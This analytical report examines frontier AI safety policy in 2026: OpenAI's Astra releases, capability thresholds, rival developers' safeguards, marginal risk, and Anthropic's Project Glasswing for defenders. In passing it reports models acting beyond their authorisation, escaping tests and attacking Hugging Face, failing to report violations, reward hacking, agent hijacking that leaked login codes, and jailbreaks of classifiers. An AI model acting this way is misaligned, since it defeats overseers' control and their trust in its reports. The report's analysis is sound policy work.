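In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI did not state how many bait tests it had run, and without that number a rate of zero is weak evidence about rare behaviour. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests, or it may behave differently in settings unlike the Hugging Face attack. A new round of red-teaming was still under way. In August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations, but the announcement contained no results from them. It included OpenAI's conclusion that the remaining risk was low enough for release, but no estimate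 of that risk. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card at launch.

It is also unclear how OpenAI applied its own rule. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August. In August OpenAI only suspected that the model had reached the Critical level, so the rule may not have applied yet, and when it confirmed the level, it already considered the safeguards sufficient. According to the announcement, the safeguards had to keep malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. But OpenAI had not published a Critical standard beforehand that outsiders could have used to check the safeguards.

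### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of persistence

On 28 September OpenAI announced it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it told users what work it had done, and a user may never learn of a violation the model does not report.

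Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont also reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

The trade-off arises because an AI agent can meet an obstacle for different reasons. A download may fail because a server is down, in which case trying another route is helpful, or because the owner has blocked access, in which case trying another route breaks a rule. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, 80 of them ordinary faults and 20 of them prohibitions, and cannot tell them apart. If it presses on half the time, it gives up on 40 faults and violates 10 prohibitions. If it presses on 90% of the time, it gives up on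 8 faults but violates 18 prohibitions.

A model that recognises prohibitions can give up less often and also commit fewer violations. If it continues past 90% of the faults but only 5% of the prohibitions, it gives up on 8 faults and commits one violation. OpenAI's tests of the first Astra suggest this is possible, since the model ignored the bait and still solved some of the hardest tasks legitimately. More training of this kind could fix GPT-6.1 Astra without making it give up too easily, but the public statements contain no estimate of how long that would take.

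OpenAI withheld the model because of its behaviour. A capability threshold doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released the model's predecessor, which was at the Critical level. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision probably helped product quality as well as safety. Jain gave no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

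### Recognising a threshold in time

OpenAI had already built Astra and begun using it internally when it found that the model might be Critical. Some thresholds for AI research make such late recognition almost certain. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so a model that meets it will already have spent those months helping to build its successors.

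Developers try to leave a margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High in cyber. The margin has to cover the time until the next test as well as the time needed to build the safeguards. If capability grows by *v* points a month, the developer tests every *i* months and the safeguards take *w* months, the alert must lie at least

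*v* × (*i* + *w*)

points below the threshold. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a test every two months and one month of work, the margin is 3.5 points. A jump like the one to Claude Mythos Preview, about eight points on Anthropic's version of the index, could pass both the alert and the threshold between two tests.

Anthropic once had a numerical margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It removed the number in October 2024 because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also reports in the same record of policy changes that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, though it considered the risk of substantially underestimating those abilities low.

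### Who checks the company's judgement

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive normally decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's scaling policy. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's framework, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

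The companies also set their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that showing a model had not reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the current version, doubling the pace of progress would mean effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. The July revision also clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow progress by as much. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been hard to define. That may well be true, but a company also has an interest in the result when it changes a definition that its models are approaching.

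Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. An independent reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer should not depend on Anthropic for income, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a review in other cases.

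In other industries, safety engineers set their criteria before they assess a product. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a rule that no single failure may cause loss of life. They find that safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with these established methods and may even undermine them.

### No common scale for capability and safety work

Even honest, competent developers could disagree about how much safety work the same model needs. Once AI automates research, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until the company has specified new standards, Google DeepMind's calls for security level 4 and a safety case, and Anthropic's calls for logs, assessments and outside review. None of the three specifies how many weeks, how many researchers or how much computing time a given level of capability requires. They also set no limit on the risk a model may cause per month, though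 such a limit would give developers a common target.

On 1 December 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity as the basis for these limits, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

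(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions, but the result also depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published results for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

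Even with a better measure of capability, developers would still have to decide how much safety work each level needs. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Developers could then test directly whether their oversight still works, but how long it would take to restore would depend on what had failed.

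## How much risk do less careful developers add, and how do careful ones respond?

A developer's safety framework covers only its own models. If a rival releases a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, a criminal can use that one instead. The benefit of a developer's extra safety work therefore depends partly on how careful other developers are, which outsiders have to judge from incomplete evidence.

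### How outsiders compare developers

Outsiders can look at a developer's published test results, the access it gives independent testers, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how it protects its weights and whether it reports incidents. They can attack a released model's safeguards without the developer's help, but for most of the rest they depend on what the developer discloses. Incident reports are also hard to interpret, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

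The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies after reviewing evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute averaged each company's grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
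| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

A company's nationality is a poor predictor of how careful it is. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and European, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher on current harms than the American companies Meta and xAI. Overall grades vary widely, but the highest is only a C+. On existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of much stronger systems, no company scored above a D+.

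The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect that incident. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it could not assess how well companies protect their weights and had to assume their official reports were truthful. Companies also score higher for openness and for agreeing with certain policies, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

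A company can also publish a strict rule and interpret it narrowly. GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and outside experts claimed that the company had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. The rule can be read either way, because OpenAI mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk but not when it lists the safeguards. The models in the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly make the same argument about them.

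### Tests of US and Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with US ones. Given publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests and the US models in 5 to 12%, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. CAISI also tested agent hijacking (prompt injection against an AI agent). DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of these tests, compared with 4% for US models.

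CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded, although an automated system that kept searching for new attacks broke through sooner than it did with closed US models. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

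CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the US models as the public gets them, with the developers' classifiers switched on. This is a reasonable way to measure misuse, because a criminal can also download the weights and remove the refusals altogether. But it doesn't show how careful Z.ai is with the version it hosts. CAISI also has an interest in the comparison, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

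A company can prevent one kind of failure well and another badly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published results for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best on prompt injection. Gray Swan compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. The reward-hacking test had only 25 scenarios, so the small differences among the leading models mean little, but a gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss.

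### Grok in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that this followed an update and an effort to make Grok "less politically correct". xAI took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts and changed its system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. The company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. If that is right, more alignment work during training might not have prevented the failure, but testing the update before release could have.

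In early January 2026, users of X got xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying users, and days later X announced that it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Musk's reply placed responsibility on users, although the company could evidently restrict the function.

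Both cases harmed people, but they are better evidence of how xAI checks its releases than of whether Grok could help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute found that, for more dangerous abilities, xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### What marginal risk measures

A less careful developer adds to the total risk only as far as its model lets something happen that would not have happened anyway. Let *R*(*S*) be the expected harm over a given period when people have access to a set *S* of models and other tools. The marginal risk of releasing model *m* is

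*R*(*S* + *m*) − *R*(*S*).

If the expected harm is 100 units a year without the model and 103 with it, the marginal risk is 3 units a year. *S* has to include what other developers will release during the period, so a developer needs to forecast its rivals' releases as well as test its own model. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months, most of the added misuse risk falls within those three months.

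The marginal risk from misuse can be much smaller than the harm people do with a model, because someone who cannot get that model may use another. This substitution doesn't apply to a model's own unauthorised actions. If an OpenAI model breaks out of a test and attacks a company, the damage adds to any that DeepSeek's models do. A rival's carelessness may therefore be a reason to loosen safeguards against misuse, but not to do less alignment work or contain models less well.

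Nobody has measured *R*(*S*) directly for severe harms, which are rare and in some cases have never happened. Developers instead compare models' capabilities and assume that a model no more capable than existing ones adds little risk.

### OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025

OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models in years. The company had already postponed them once when Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced another delay on 12 July 2025, days before the planned launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them, so it had to consider how other people might later modify the models.

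In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of a well-resourced attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system and retrieving hidden text.

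Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model from April 2025 that OpenAI had placed below its High level in both fields. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models on 5 August, about three weeks after its planned July date.

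Staying below the High level is an absolute standard, which gpt-oss would have met even if no other open model had existed. The comparison with DeepSeek and the others concerns marginal risk, and its result would have been different a year earlier, when the open models were weaker. OpenAI's case was comparatively strong because gpt-oss also met the absolute standard.

The study could test only the training methods and tools of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. An attacker in 2027 can use better training data and connect the model to better software. The researchers also could not prove that the deliberately bad case they tested was the worst possible one. By 2027, though, the attacker will probably have stronger open models to choose from, so better data and software may add little to the risk from gpt-oss itself.

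### How small additions accumulate

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 less than a year after gpt-oss was released. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with about 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A month later, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with the weights due within 11 days (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

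Each new model may be only a little more dangerous than the one before it. But suppose that every developer may release a model if this raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. After *n* such releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.05^*n*.

After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled, even though every developer kept to the limit. At an industry-wide rate of one release every two months, 15 releases take two and a half years. The rule fails because each release raises the baseline for the next one.

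A similar problem arises when two developers act at the same time. Suppose two companies have equally capable open-weight models ready, and publishing either one, or both, would raise the expected harm from 10 to 20 units a year. If each company takes the other's release for granted, each calculates a marginal risk of zero. Together they add 10 units, which they could have avoided if both had waited. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that cannot influence the others, but for a group of companies, or a government that can regulate all of them, the relevant figure is the total risk added by their releases.

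A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI defines its High level in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model stays above the threshold even if a rival has released a similar one. But the developer may then burden legitimate users by restricting abilities that criminals can get for free elsewhere.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses this drawback in a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to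 support this claim.

The case for such a clause is that one developer's safeguards do little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that writes exploits, a classifier that blocks the same work on OpenAI's servers mostly inconveniences security staff with legitimate reasons to ask. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. Staying "more protective" than a developer with no effective safeguards is a very low standard, and if several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful one sets the minimum standard for all of them. The clause relies on the requirement not to raise the overall risk to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

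The clause could soon matter. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By June, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6's cyber skills in CAISI's tests. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of High, since Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's model may differ. But if open models stay only months behind, developers will repeatedly have to decide whether to relax. OpenAI may also change the clause's wording when it finishes rewriting the framework.

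Anthropic originally pledged to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a company with no lead paused, a less careful developer might get ahead.

Anthropic may rarely meet this condition, however. If US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, Anthropic will often have no significant lead, and the pledge would then not require it to pause even when the risk is high. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic can be excused from pausing just because a rival is close behind, even if that rival is careful.

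The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Its reviewers complain that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a joint slowdown or pause, but only if competitors in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None has promised to go first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end such a pause.

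### Should careful developers stay at the front?

Many people who worry about AI work for companies that build the strongest models. They usually argue that someone will build these models anyway, so it is better if careful developers build them first. Critics dispute each of the several premises this argument relies on.

It assumes that rivals will go ahead whatever the careful developer does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, illustrates this with two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the other country does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it falls to 10%. Against a rival that is certain to rush, rushing yourself lowers the risk by 10 points. Against a rival that would have waited, it raises the risk by 40. If *p* is the probability that the rival rushes in any case, rushing lowers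 the expected risk only when

10*p* > 40(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must exceed 80%. This leaves out any preference about which country should shape the future. The percentages are invented, but they show that "others might build it" is not enough. Carlsmith also warns that a belief that rivals will rush can prove self-fulfilling, a problem that belongs to the theory of races.

For rushing to help, the careful developer must also be safer than the company that would take its place. If its own risk in Carlsmith's example were 58% instead of 50%, rushing would lower the overall risk only if the rival were at least 96% likely to rush. The published ratings support the view that Anthropic is more careful than xAI, but give much less support for a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, its closest rival in the index. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have also both escaped from tests. thezvi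 accepts that Anthropic sets a standard for others but considers even that standard "woefully inadequate".

Another premise is that a company at the front can use its position to make the whole industry safer. It can study the strongest models, advise governments with some authority and use part of its lead to do safety work. Carlsmith calls this last option "burning a lead", and points out that the extra time can't exceed the length of the lead. If every company races to build a lead to use later, none may have much of one. A company that drops out of the race can still publish safety research and devote more of its resources to that research, though it will work with weaker models.

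In his second essay on pacing, as thezvi presents it, Amodei says Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

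This distinction weakens the case for being first. A company can set an example from second place, as thezvi says Amodei admits, and can wait several weeks for safety work without losing its influence. It probably has to stay close to the front, since a company far behind would attract fewer job candidates and customers. But a company that wants to outrun unsafe developers loses part of the benefit each week it waits.

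Staying close to the front can also push rivals to go faster. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic. The argument for staying holds only if the safety benefit is larger than the harm from a faster race, and the evidence for either is mostly anecdotal.

Finally, the careful developer must remain careful even when this means losing revenue or its lead over rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he promises to stop if the company can no longer build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would recognise that moment. In November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors continued to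 release models. These decisions show that a leading company can wait without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. The weakened pledges make it less certain that such a company would still wait if the delay were longer and a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

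## What does holding a dangerous model back for defenders achieve?

A developer can let some people use a model without releasing it to the public. If the model is good at hacking, a restricted release gives software companies and security teams time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally strong tool. Those repairs still help if a careless rival later publishes a model of the same strength, whereas a developer's safeguards limit misuse of only its own model.

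A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a way of using that flaw, and a patch is the repair. Early access to a model mainly speeds up the first step of the repair process, which is finding the flaw. Someone then has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and test a patch. Attackers can still exploit the flaw until users install the patch.

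Suppose the new model could exploit *F* serious flaws. Let *p*₁ be the share that users have repaired by the time attackers get an equal tool, if defenders had early access, and *p*₀ the share they would have repaired without it. The head start then removes

*F* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

flaws from the attackers' reach. With 1,000 flaws, and shares of 40% and 30%, it removes 100. If defenders find all 1,000 but nobody repairs them, it removes none.

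### From internal use to public release

Claude Mythos Preview is the main test so far of holding a dangerous model back for defenders. Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The release dates are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version of Mythos Preview |
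| 7 April | Glasswing partners get a stronger version |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both new models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

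In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the public still had to wait because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic then moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are their 5.1 successors. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small gap in the classifiers would be less likely to let a dangerous request through.

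Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

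The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

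If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, although it reports that CAISI also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for two weeks, but it did not cover older models, so the defenders should still have been able to use Mythos Preview.

### What the wait cost Anthropic

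On 21 October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin, a critic who had accused the company of racing to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that the company had first planned to release the model in February and used the extra time to build safeguards. Amodei estimates that Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

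Four months is a generous count, since only 105 days, or about three and a half months, passed between the first internal use on 24 February and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for only the last 63 of those days. The February version was also much weaker at hacking than the one partners received in April, so Anthropic did not have a finished model for the whole period.

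Anthropic would have had to delay the public release even without Project Glasswing, because by its own account the model's safeguards weren't ready until June. It could have given defenders access and still released the model publicly as soon as the safeguards were ready, so helping defenders doesn't fully explain the lost lead. For the programme itself, Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, and its staff spent time checking and reporting what the models found.

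### How much defenders found and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

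Nobody has published a total for the repairs these companies made. Anthropic keeps a public count of vulnerability reports and patches for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest ones on 2 November.

| Open-source software, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
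|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150 new ones. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws still open in November would take nearly four years to patch, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, and they count a flaw as patched once maintainers publish a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

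The models' mistakes explain little of the backlog. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94%. This rate includes already known flaws and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). No person had yet reviewed most of the findings outside those 6,376.

Maintainers are short of time too. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, not counting the many that were still unpatched. A company can move faster because it repairs its own code. In three weeks, businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a new security product that used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already publicly available. That was over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then.

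The official count also has problems. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger of findings about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%, so the headline number of serious flaws may be too high. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

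However, Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers publish without announcing them. It has also removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the November totals. Neither the missed patches nor the removals are likely to close a gap of more than 4,000 flaws.

Anthropic has responded to the backlog by expanding the project. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* also describes a plan to shift the company's support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, repairing them and getting patches to users. More help with these later steps would do the most good, because otherwise more partners with the same tool would produce more reports for the same overworked maintainers.

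### Was Mythos Preview dangerous enough to hold back?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He disputed that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without publishing details. He also found it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws.

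Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough outside review, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

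Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In 21 organisations, recorded high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for far more searching than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

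Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, suggest the same. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is an unusually hard case, because so many people and programs had already searched it.

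These doubts weaken the claim that defenders could not have started without Mythos Preview more than they weaken the case for keeping it from attackers. Defenders could probably have found many flaws with older models if someone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview still saved them time, which was their scarcest resource, because it raised fewer false alarms and identified more accurately which flaws mattered. Attackers, however, need working exploits, and Mythos Preview was much better than older models at producing them.

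The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could use a stronger model without restrictions. Some sceptics cite it because GPT-5.5 had cyber scores similar to those of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the models looked alike partly because some testers used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the difference hardly showed. GPT-5.5 also runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can block requests and close accounts.

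Another suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model to the public. Its rivals were somewhat behind, so waiting would have seemed to carry little risk. The terms of Fable 5's return fit a capacity shortage. Subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it separately. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic doubled its safeguards team, and both reasons could have played a part. If capacity was short, early access still helped defenders just as much, but Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggests, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

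### When does the defenders' window close?

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can freely use an equally strong tool. If the safeguards on Fable 5 hold, its public release did not end that head start. The clearest end point is the day an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

No published test shows that this has happened. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both fell short of the leading US models in government tests in the summer of 2026. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models, which puts it at about their spring 2026 level. It may therefore have come close to Mythos Preview, but the lag is not a direct comparison between the two.

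Measurements put open-weight models four to seven months behind the usual trend in cyber skills and Mythos Preview seven months ahead of it. If both gaps hold, a rough forecast is that open-weight models should match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's whole range of three to 13 months widens the forecast to between November 2026 and December 2027. Defenders would then have about a year in total, compared with 63 days before the public release.

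Attackers could get an equally capable model sooner by stealing one, or by bypassing the safeguards of a public model such as Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Amodei also worries that a model distilled from Claude would gain the dangerous abilities without the restrictions.

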